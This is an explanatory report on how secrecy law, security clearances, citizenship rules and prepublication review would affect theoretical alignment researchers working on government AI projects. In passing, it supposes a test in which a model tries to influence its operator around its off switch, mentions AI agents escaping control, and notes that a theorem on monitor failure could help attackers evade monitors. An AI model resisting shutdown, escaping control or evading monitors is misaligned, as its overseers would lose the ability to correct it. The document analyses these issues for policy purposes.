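# Secrecy, security clearances and government employment as obstacles for theoretical alignment researchers

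## Government alignment projects and two objections to staffing them with theorists

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers train modern AI models on large amounts of data and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a model can pass its developers' tests while having learned something other than what they wanted. Researchers in AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations work on this problem. Since 2023 several writers, and one commission that advises the US Congress, have called for governments to run AI projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of these projects would mainly aim to solve alignment, while others would build powerful AI and might include an alignment team.

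Either kind of project could employ a government theory team, meaning a small group that does theoretical work on alignment as government employees or contractors. One objection to such a team, the isolation objection, is that secrecy rules would cut it off from public discussion and so make its work worse. The other, the recruitment objection, is that many of the best theorists could not or would not take the jobs.

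### Conceptual alignment research

Conceptual alignment research, the theoretical part of the field, relies mainly on definitions, arguments and proofs, without large experiments. For example, a researcher might define an AI system that does not resist being switched off as one that gains nothing by causing or preventing the press of its off switch. A critic may answer that such a system also gains nothing by keeping the switch in working order, so the researcher has to revise the definition.

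This kind of work needs few people. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* recommends four introductory series to newcomers, each with only one or two named authors. One series, *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

The basic terms are still in dispute, including "conceptual". *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) divided the field in two, and the researcher Rob Bensinger asked in the top-rated comment what the post's phrase about "formalizing all of philosophy" could mean. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later distinguished kinds of research by how people judge their quality. In some research they check whether a number went up, and in what he calls normal science they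 check predictions against data or check the mathematics. Conceptual research allows none of these checks, so people have to judge it by "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy, where Carlsmith considers the record of agreement and clear progress much weaker. A commenter on the website LessWrong objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress far more than Carlsmith allowed, and gave the example of wildly different published figures for how fast the body reabsorbs neurotransmitters.

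Carlsmith defines conceptual work more narrowly than usual, because he counts proofs as normal science. A small group of mathematicians with clearances can check a proof in isolation. But whether the theorem's definitions capture anything desirable in an AI system is a matter for argument, and a small group may share a blind spot about it. The isolation objection is therefore strongest against the work that Carlsmith calls conceptual.

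### The Alignment Forum

Much of this argument takes place on the Alignment Forum, a public website where researchers post drafts, proofs and objections and answer comments, usually before or instead of publishing in a journal. The team behind LessWrong launched it in 2018. Within about three years, several hundred researchers had contributed roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

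Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but in 2021 only about 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review. People usually become members only after several existing members have taken an interest in their work, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Non-members' submissions go into a queue, and in a notice the Forum promises them a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection. Submissions appear on LessWrong immediately, whatever the decision, and anyone can discuss them there. Members can also promote posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum, according to the Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

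The restriction was deliberate. In the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, one of the organisers recalled that researchers had almost unanimously refused to take part in an open online forum because they expected the comments to be poor. So theorists in this field do not object to closed groups as such. They have built a forum where a small group writes, anyone can read, and an unknown reader's good objection can reach the group, whereas a classified project would also restrict who can read.

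A journal paper goes to a few referees before other people see it, and the referees' objections usually stay private. On the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher publishes first, readers vote and object in public, and the researcher then replies or edits the text. The entry standard also differs from a journal's, because the Forum welcomes any thought a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. Its founders preferred this arrangement to journals because they considered the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its problems and methods.

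### What the proposals assume about secrecy and staff

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Only authorised people may see it. A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may receive such information. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person may see only the classified information their task requires.

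The call for a government project with the most official standing came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority grade for defence orders. The recommendation does not mention alignment, secrecy or staffing. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would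 have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. A theorist on this project would probably be a company employee, under whatever secrecy terms the contract contained. An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal endorsed the commission's idea but called for alignment research to have priority, with many research directions under way at once.

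Samuel Hammond had made alignment the purpose of the project a year and a half earlier. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Hammond proposed a joint venture between the leading AI companies and a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. Officials would sort research by risk:

- Green work, on the abilities of existing models, would continue undisturbed.
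- Orange work, on models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, would require companies to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits.
- Red work, on the largest training runs, could take place only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. These would be top secret, and the participating companies would have clearance to work there.

Other government data centres would be open to outside academics who study the inner workings of models. Independent alignment organisations such as Redwood Research would have a large say in the project's research priorities, if the government did not recruit them "to run it". In Hammond's proposal, secrecy applies to models and training runs. A theorist who trains no models would seem to belong in the green tier, though Hammond does not discuss this. A theorist recruited to help run the project would need to know what happened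 in the red tier.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the US government could limit the risks if it centralised AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Each alignment research agenda would have its own sub-team, because nobody yet knows which agenda will work. The sub-teams would meet regularly to compare results and could merge to pursue a promising direction. A separate internal audit team would look for failures in the project's alignment methods. The audit team would in effect substitute for outside criticism, although Hastings-Woodhouse does not present it that way and includes no rules on publication. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions in passing that, in this scenario, the government may have "drafted" most employees of the AI companies into the project.

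Hastings-Woodhouse would place research on verifying international AI agreements outside the core project, with "less stringent security clearances", because it is less sensitive than the models and can proceed without them. The same is true of much conceptual alignment research, so a similar arrangement could apply to theorists.

The most secretive of the proposals contains a counterargument. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a single international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. The facility would vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states, because a safety result can also increase capabilities. For example, publishing a way to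 get the same ability from a smaller opaque model might make the largest models much stronger. This worry applies to theory that yields a design method, but hardly to an argument that some definition of honesty is incoherent. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues leave fundamental safety problems, including formal proofs and eventually value alignment, to researchers outside the facility. They also concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could slow it down.

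A large government project need not be secret. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, note that the Apollo programme was public and civilian-led, and cost about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.4 percent a year. They want an AGI programme modelled on Apollo, with heavy investment in safety research. The Manhattan Project comparison nonetheless remains influential in American debate. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that it has prevailed over dozens of rival analogies, and cites the energy secretary's phrase "Manhattan Project 2" for the AI race. The Department of Energy already leads one large programme, the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is to speed up research with AI, which is a different task from aligning AI. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward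 AI research*, reported that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects.

### The isolation objection

The isolation objection rests on three premises:

1. The team's work, or its staff, would fall under secrecy rules.
2. Those rules would keep the members out of public discussion.
3. Conceptual work suffers without that discussion.

All three premises have to hold. Premise 1 covers staff as well as work because a theorist who writes about nothing classified may still have obligations from having seen a classified model. The evidence here is legal texts and the designs themselves, which differ so much that the answer will depend on which one a government picks.

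Whether secrecy rules would silence the members (premise 2) also depends partly on the law, but more on how agencies apply it. Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have published research, and so have mathematicians who worked for secret cryptography agencies. However, a rule that let researchers publish finished papers only after official approval might suit those who write for journals and still end the exchange of rough ideas in comment threads.

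The claim that conceptual work would suffer (premise 3) is the hardest to test, because outsiders cannot see a secret theory team's output to compare it with a public team's. Indirect evidence comes from the record of the Forum, where one can look for cases in which a stranger's comment changed a result; models and experiments on groups that share less; statistical studies of past secrecy in science; and the history of cryptography, where secret and public researchers worked on the same mathematics. Only the Forum's record concerns alignment itself, and its contributors were free to post, so it cannot be used to judge how well they would have done without that freedom. An isolated team might also find critics internally, perhaps in AI systems. Carlsmith expects these systems to become able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts, but thinks people will have the most trouble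 judging such work where it is conceptual.

Moving the theorists outside the secure facility, as the MAGIC footnote suggests, would remove most of the problem but create a smaller one. The need-to-know rule would keep them from finding out what the people inside had learned about the strongest models, so their theories might gradually stop matching the systems they were supposed to describe.

### The recruitment objection

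The recruitment objection has two premises, numbered on from the first three:

4. Secrecy and hiring rules would bar many key researchers.
5. Many of the rest would decline.

The two objections add up, so neither has to be true of most researchers. If, hypothetically, the rules barred half the field and half of the rest declined, a quarter would be left. A quarter of the Forum's 50 to 100 members in 2021 is between 12 and 25 people, which is enough for a small team. The objection therefore succeeds only if the team cannot replace the missing people, which a head count cannot establish.

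The evidence on who would be barred (premise 4) comes from rules on citizenship, clearances and hiring. The evidence on who would decline (premise 5) comes from pay scales, the careers of researchers who have accepted or left government posts, and what researchers have said about such work. Their stated views are not fully reliable, since people who dismiss a hypothetical job sometimes take the real one. The two objections are also connected here, because a theorist who expects to lose the Forum's criticism has a reason to decline the post, whether or not the rules would actually cause that loss.

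## What secrecy rules would let a government theorist publish

People who want secrecy around frontier AI research mainly cite the risk of theft. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and special forces operators. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The researcher said the company left the flaws open for months.

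A theorist doesn't need access to the weights, but Harris and Harris also want to protect ideas. Researchers told them that a single algorithmic insight could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers published three conceptually simple techniques that Harris and Harris say raised efficiency more than tenfold. Harris and Harris would therefore move the project's research, including work on algorithms, to guarded sites far from cities and monitor the staff's communications.

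So theory is not exempt from secrecy just because it contains no weights or code, though the argument for secrecy is again weaker for criticism of definitions than for design methods. Harris and Harris describe the companies' route to superintelligence as a simple recipe that needs no major conceptual breakthroughs, and say that even the best-developed plans for controlling the result do need them. If they are right, a good alignment idea would do little to speed up a rival. It might even make the rival's system less likely to escape control, and they also want the United States to prepare for such an escape.

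Some alignment theory is more sensitive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings, came partly out of alignment research and also made chatbots much more useful. A theorem about when a monitoring system fails could help an attacker get past one in use. If several government theorists suddenly began posting about the same kind of failure, readers might guess that the project's own model had failed that way.

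Even a contributor to War on the Rocks (2025) who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy accepts that transparency is a limited answer to Chinese espionage and sabotage. But security slows research, and Harris and Harris consider falling behind China because of that delay just as bad as falling behind through theft. They propose software that makes secure work less cumbersome. That would help engineers more than theorists, because secrecy mainly deprives theorists of people to argue with.

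### Who may classify, and what

In the United States, most secrecy rests on a presidential order. The current one is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification, cited it as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

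1. The official has classification authority, either from the president or by written delegation.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or the information comes from work by or for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Because of condition 2, no official can use this order to classify a theorem that an independent researcher proves at home, whatever the theorem is about. The same theorem would meet condition 2 if a government employee or contractor proved it at work.

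The categories in condition 3 are broad and include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. But the White House order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". An official who significantly doubts that information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified, though nobody can enforce that rule in court.

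Whether alignment theory is "clearly related" to national security depends partly on how the government describes the subject. That description changed in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to prioritise research on AI reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. The memorandum does not classify such research, although it provides for a classified annex. But an official who wanted to classify a theorem about steerability could now cite it to show that the subject is a national security priority, while one who preferred to release the theorem could cite the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026),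 which promises to roll back over-classification that keeps experts from taking part.

Most classification requires no new decision by a senior official. Agencies write guides that list which topics are classified and at what level. Anyone who summarises or extracts classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. A theorist who writes "this would explain the behaviour in last week's test" in a notebook may therefore have to mark the page as classified, even if the rest is algebra. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not.

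Under the White House order, information does not automatically lose its classification when someone publishes it without permission. If a newspaper printed the project's test results, other people on the Alignment Forum could discuss them, but the project's theorists, who would know whether the results were accurate, still could not.

Staff who think their agency has classified something wrongly may challenge the decision, and the order directs agencies to encourage this. The final appeal goes to an interagency panel. ISOO reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, including requests from the public as well as staff challenges, and that over half were there because an agency had missed its own deadlines. A theorist could not count on a ruling before the discussion had moved on.

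### Federally funded research outside the secret system

A theorist at a university has much more protection. President Reagan issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American research. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson had found that Soviet agencies acquired a good deal of American technology, but universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss.

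NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the research. It must decide whether to do so before it awards the grant or contract, and review its grants periodically. It may not leave research unclassified while requiring the researcher to get permission to talk about it.

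Later administrations have kept the policy. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2010 the Defense Department told its staff it would place no other restrictions on such research. The directive makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this a loophole. The statutes include export-control law, which can treat a technical conversation with a foreign colleague as an export. The loophole is small for open posts, because the Commerce Department's export regulations do not cover unclassified information that its author has already published, and they count unrestricted posting on the internet as publication.

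NSDD-189 covers federally funded work at "colleges, universities and laboratories". A university theory group paid through an unclassified grant clearly fits this description. A group inside an agency fits it less well, because an employer can set rules for its own staff that it could not attach to a grant. The directive is also only presidential policy, so a president can withdraw it. Under the White House's 2026 strategy, funded research would face more security, including automated vetting of proposals and, in some cases, continuous monitoring of projects. These measures affect who gets funded and who monitors the work, but do not in themselves restrict publication.

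### Secrecy over private ideas

The government can sometimes restrict research that it neither paid for nor owns. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations examined patents, public cryptography and atomic energy, where this had happened or might happen.

Atomic energy has the strictest rule. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, which follows the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whether that person is a weapons laboratory employee or an undergraduate. Ordinary classified information becomes secret only when an official classifies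 it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a student at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the paper.

Courts have hardly tested the rule. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author, Howard Morland, had used no classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much the same information, so no higher court ruled on it.

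Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could classify sensitive AI research in general, and that the Atomic Energy Act could be the model. They also expect legal problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. An advance ban on publication, called a prior restraint, is lawful only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Supreme Court applied that test in 1971, when it allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher think a court would want hard evidence of the danger, and that arguments about future superintelligence might not be enough.

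This strongly protects independent theorists but does little for government theorists, whose work already falls under the presidential order. The Atomic Energy Act could also affect them indirectly. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights might be Restricted Data if users can extract nuclear weapons information from them. In that case, a theorist would need nuclear clearance to examine the model, even for a question unrelated to weapons.

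Patent law matters less, because its secrecy orders apply to patent applications and nobody can patent a theorem. The orders don't affect a theorist who posts a proof without filing an application. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office must order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency finds that publication would harm national security. The order lasts a year, the agency can have it renewed, and it can apply to an invention with no government funding. The Patents Act 1977 gives the British patent office a similar power.

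### Prepublication review

Classification applies to documents and facts. People who have had access to classified information are also subject to prepublication review, which requires them to submit certain writings for approval before anyone else sees them. How much they must submit depends on the agreements they signed, and the main American ones all bind the signer for life.

| Agreement | Who signs | What the signer must submit | Time allowed for review |
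| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Form 312 | Everyone who receives access to classified information | Nothing routinely, but the signer must check with an official if unsure whether information is classified | None stated |
| Form 4414 | People with access to sensitive compartmented information, mostly intelligence that agencies keep in separate compartments | Any writing, even fiction, that contains such information, describes related activities, or that the signer has reason to believe derives from it | 30 working days |
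| CIA secrecy agreement | CIA employees and contractors | Any writing that mentions intelligence data or activities | 30 days as a general rule |

A theorist with an ordinary clearance would not have to submit every post. Compartmented access, which a secret AI project might well require, carries a heavier duty to submit. The agreements cover what people write "in any form", including blog comments as well as books.

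The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ordered Snepp to hand over all the profits because he had broken his agreement to submit the manuscript. Three justices dissented. A theorist who has signed such an agreement therefore cannot defend skipping the review by showing that the text was harmless.

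The courts have also limited what reviewers may do. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the CIA could stop a former officer from publishing classified information, but not unclassified information, and that it had to respond promptly to submissions. *McGehee v. Casey* (1983) allowed authors to ask a court whether the agency had classified a passage properly. A reviewer therefore cannot legally suppress an unclassified proof, but can delay it or decide that it is classified. The author may then dispute that decision in court at their own expense. The White House order's internal process for challenging classification excludes writings under prepublication review.

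Five former officials later sued, arguing that the whole system was slow, vague and arbitrary. One of them, the former navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for the review of his book about the torture of prisoners. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), an appeals court relied on *Snepp* to reject their challenge, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Fallon's wait says little about how long a review of two pages of mathematics would take, since his book dealt with a secret programme and several agencies had an interest in it. But it shows that an agency can miss its target by months without losing in court.

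### Rules for unclassified government work

A government theorist who never sees classified material may still face limits on publishing. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their job. When they speak as citizens on public matters, courts weigh their interest in speaking against the employer's interests. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Court struck down a law that had stopped most federal employees from accepting payment for articles and speeches, even on subjects unrelated to their work. But in *Weaver v. United States Information Agency* (1996), an appeals court upheld a rule that employees must submit their writing on matters of official concern for review before publishing it.

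Publishing in a personal capacity is of limited use to an alignment theorist on a government alignment team, because their own writing would cover the same subject as their job. Federal ethics rules let employees write about their field in their own time, but restrict payment for writing that relates to official duties and forbid the use of non-public information. An institute that tests unreleased models will hold plenty of such information, much of it confidential to the companies that supplied the models.

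How easily a government theorist can publish officially depends partly on the agency. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sends manuscripts to technical readers and an editorial review board. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose 2008 communications order treats research separately from policy statements and bars managers from refusing a research paper because of its implications for policy, budgets or management, though it does not guarantee a quick decision.

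Contractors, such as the companies in the US-China commission's plan, face another set of rules. A standard clause in defence contracts forbids them to release unclassified information about the contract without written approval, which they must request at least ten business days in advance. The clause makes an exception if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. That determination could matter more to a theorist at such a company than anything in the classification order, but the company's own confidentiality agreement would still apply.

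### British law

British civil servants face a stricter rule. The Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. Under the Civil Service Management Code, departments must also require staff to get clearance before publishing anything that draws on official information or experience. Both rules cover unclassified work, so they apply to theorists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A civil servant can be dismissed for breaching the Civil Service Code, but a breach is not in itself a crime.

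The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties of up to two years in prison. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work, even if the disclosure does no harm. Ministers can extend this rule by written notice to other people whose work is connected with those services. Other civil servants and government contractors commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging and concerns a listed subject such as intelligence, international relations or defence, which includes research on military equipment. Conceptual alignment work at a civil institute would normally fall outside the list, but the same work on a military model might not.

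The Act has no public-interest defence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, found this compatible with freedom of expression because a former intelligence officer could ask for permission to speak and challenge a refusal in court. The Lords had already reached a result much like *Snepp* in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000). They awarded the government the unpaid royalties from the memoirs of George Blake, an intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, even though the book's contents were no longer confidential when it was published.

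### A two-page proof sketch in three workplaces

Suppose a theorist finishes a two-page sketch of a proof at ten in the morning that an AI agent indifferent to its off switch will build only successors with the same indifference. The theorist wants to post it on the Alignment Forum at noon. By two o'clock, a commenter might point out that the proof fails if the agent can influence who holds the switch. The theorist might see a possible repair and want to reply before the commenter loses interest.

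**A civil institute without classified access.** No secrecy law in either country blocks the exchange, so its speed depends on management. If theorists have standing permission to post and comment on abstract work, the exchange can finish in an afternoon. If the institute reviews every post as it would a manuscript, the sketch may take weeks to reach readers, and the two o'clock reply would need its own approval. Some self-censorship is likely even with standing permission. A theorist may avoid a topic that would embarrass the minister or a company that has lent the institute a model.

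Even here, the theorist's own judgment can trigger a prohibition on publishing. Under the White House order, any employee, contractor or grantee who produces something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. If our theorist noticed that the sketch also described a general way to defeat off switches, and thought this dangerous enough to classify, the noon post would have to wait for the agency's decision.

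If the same institute had cleared staff, little would formally change for a theorist who had signed only Standard Form 312, since the sketch contains nothing secret. But suppose that the week before, the theorist had read classified test results in which a model tried to influence its human operator and left the switch alone. The commenter's objection would then be close to something the theorist knew from a secret source. The theorist might have found the repair anyway, but could not be sure.

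For a theorist with compartmented access, reason to believe that the repair derives from those results is enough to trigger a review. If the reviewers take the full 30 working days, the reply comes six weeks late. If an opening post and four substantive replies each waited that long, the thread would take 30 weeks. This is the slow end of the range, since a friendly reviewer could clear two pages in an hour, but the theorist cannot promise a commenter a faster reply.

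Self-censorship does the most harm in a government institute where theorists have access to classified information. If a theorist answered harmless comments but ignored a sensitive one, a regular reader might notice and draw the right conclusion. It is safer to avoid the subject altogether, but the subjects a theorist would avoid are those on which they know most about real systems. The institute could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a list of topics that need no review, or by giving only some theorists classified access.

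In a compartmented project, the classification guide might list "methods for controlling the system" as secret. The sketch would then be secret as soon as the theorist connected it to the project's model, and the theorist would have had to write it on an offline computer. If the project did not officially exist, the theorist could not explain why the question mattered. Reviewers might still release a version that mentioned only an abstract agent, since the law gives them no power over unclassified mathematics, but the theorist could not discuss whether its assumptions fit any real system. The theorist could read the comment at home at two o'clock and take the objection to work the next day. The commenter would get no reply and never find out whether the repair worked unless the project declassified it. By default, a document is declassified after ten years if the official who classifies it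 cannot set an earlier date.

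## Who could be hired: clearances, citizenship and pay

For secret work, a US agency can normally hire only citizens who can get a security clearance. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines the obstacles to bringing outside AI experts into the US government for days, weeks or a few months during a crisis, such as the escape of an AI agent. LawAI interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, then compared the legal routes for hiring, including whom each route covers, how long it takes, who pays and what work it allows. A government theory team would last for years, so it could tolerate delays that a crisis response could not, but it would run into the time limits on temporary appointments.

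### Getting and keeping a US clearance

A researcher can apply for a clearance only if an employer sponsors the application. At U.S. intelligence agencies, vetting starts only after a conditional job offer, according to the Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

The applicant then completes a questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, foreign travel and relatives abroad. It also asks about foreign nationals the applicant has had close or continuing contact with in the past seven years, including contact based on common interests. An alignment theorist who has worked on a definition with a colleague in London for two years would probably have to list that colleague. Agencies began collecting a replacement form in early 2026. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the Performance Accountability Council, which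 oversees vetting reform, describes the new form as less burdensome and sets September 2027 as the date for using it in all vetting.

Investigators check records and interview the applicant's relatives, friends, employers, colleagues and neighbours. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test or a psychological examination. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most investigations and is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions (DCSA, 2025).

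Officials called adjudicators then judge the file against thirteen guidelines, including those on foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, drugs, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Under the foreign influence guideline, they consider whether another government could pressure the applicant through a relative, friend or investment abroad, and they take the country into account. A co-author in London should therefore matter much less than a parent in Beijing. Debt matters because someone who cannot pay may be easier to bribe. Adjudicators weigh the whole record, and few facts disqualify an applicant automatically.

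Current use of illegal drugs disqualifies a candidate by statute. Agencies have discretion over past use and apply it unevenly. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others may discount use that ended several years ago. Agencies also seem to grant waivers without a consistent standard. LawAI expects the drug rules to exclude or discourage more candidates in places like Silicon Valley. Several alignment non-profits are based in nearby Berkeley, so the rules may affect alignment research more than most branches of mathematics.

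Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Automated systems check cleared people's records continuously, whereas investigators used to return every few years. Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017, cleared people must also get approval before private foreign travel. They must report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information, but not limited or casual public contact. Exchanging comments with foreign nationals on the Alignment Forum should therefore need no report, but years of private correspondence with one of them probably would. A theorist would need approval before attending a workshop in Prague on holiday.

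### How long a clearance takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in September 2026 that a first Top Secret clearance for a defence contractor's employee took 243 days on average. Opening the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A first Secret clearance took 197 days on average. These averages cover every case, but the government's earlier figures left out the slowest tenth, so it is hard to tell how waiting times have changed.

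In March, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, on the older measure. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review* reported government-wide times of 205 and 92 days in late 2025. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) notes that the government-wide averages include a very large number of new military recruits, so they are a poor guide for a civilian specialist.

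| Cases | What the average covers | Secret | Top Secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors, September 2026 | All cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Contractors, March 2026 | Fastest 90 percent | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, late 2025 | Fastest 90 percent | 92 days | 205 days |

A theorist with several foreign co-authors and a degree from abroad could easily fall into the slowest tenth of cases. Intelligence agencies tell applicants to expect nine to twelve months, and LawAI estimates that Top Secret clearance with compartmented access takes at least six months, and often a year or more.

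Older official figures for how long clearances take are too low. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, a third of it by 20 percent or more. The main cause was a faulty calculation method, which officials said they had corrected for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

The average investigation for the highest-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret clearance, fell from 157 to 60 days between mid-2025 and mid-2026 on the older measure, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA is also speeding up background checks by automating small decisions and passing the results to a person, according to the agency's account in DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. But for contractors, adjudication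 now takes longer than the investigation, and DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the middle of the year. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

About 80 percent of workers under vetting can start before it is finished, on a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. This estimate comes from the Performance Accountability Council, which based it on incomplete returns and included low-risk jobs. To see classified information before vetting is finished, a new employee also needs an interim clearance. This can save several months, but one expert told LawAI that some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that there is little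 point in having one.

Waiting for a clearance is mostly an inconvenience for a theorist, because conceptual work needs no laboratory and an applicant can keep an existing job and continue posting in public until it arrives. Some people will still give up. The Performance Accountability Council says many otherwise qualified candidates have passed up government work to avoid vetting, but it gives no number and acknowledges that it needs better data on applicants' experience.

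### Citizenship

Researchers who are not US citizens are not eligible for security clearances. Agencies can sometimes give them limited access to classified information by other means, but only as an exception in individual cases, so a secret project could not build its theory team that way.

The number of researchers this excludes is harder to establish. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. But that share includes naturalised citizens and may include Americans with foreign doctorates, and both groups can apply for a clearance. LawAI cites a more direct measure from a White House report, which found that non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded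 in 2022. That figure covers only new graduates, some of whom will naturalise or leave.

Both numbers describe AI research in general, most of which has nothing to do with alignment theory. LawAI suggests that safety researchers at non-profits are more likely to be citizens than researchers at large technology companies, partly because small organisations are less able to sponsor visas. If so, the share of non-citizens among theorists at American non-profits is lower than the general figures imply. But those figures leave out theorists who never moved to the United States, and people in any country can submit work to the Alignment Forum. If a project wanted the best theorists from anywhere, the excluded share could be higher than among those who already live in America.

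The field is also so small that the citizenship of particular researchers matters more than the percentage who are American. Suppose only three researchers understand some approach to alignment well enough to extend it. If one is Canadian, an American project restricted to citizens could still hire the other two and have most of the relevant knowledge. If all three are Canadian, the project would have none of that knowledge, even if 90 percent of alignment theorists were American.

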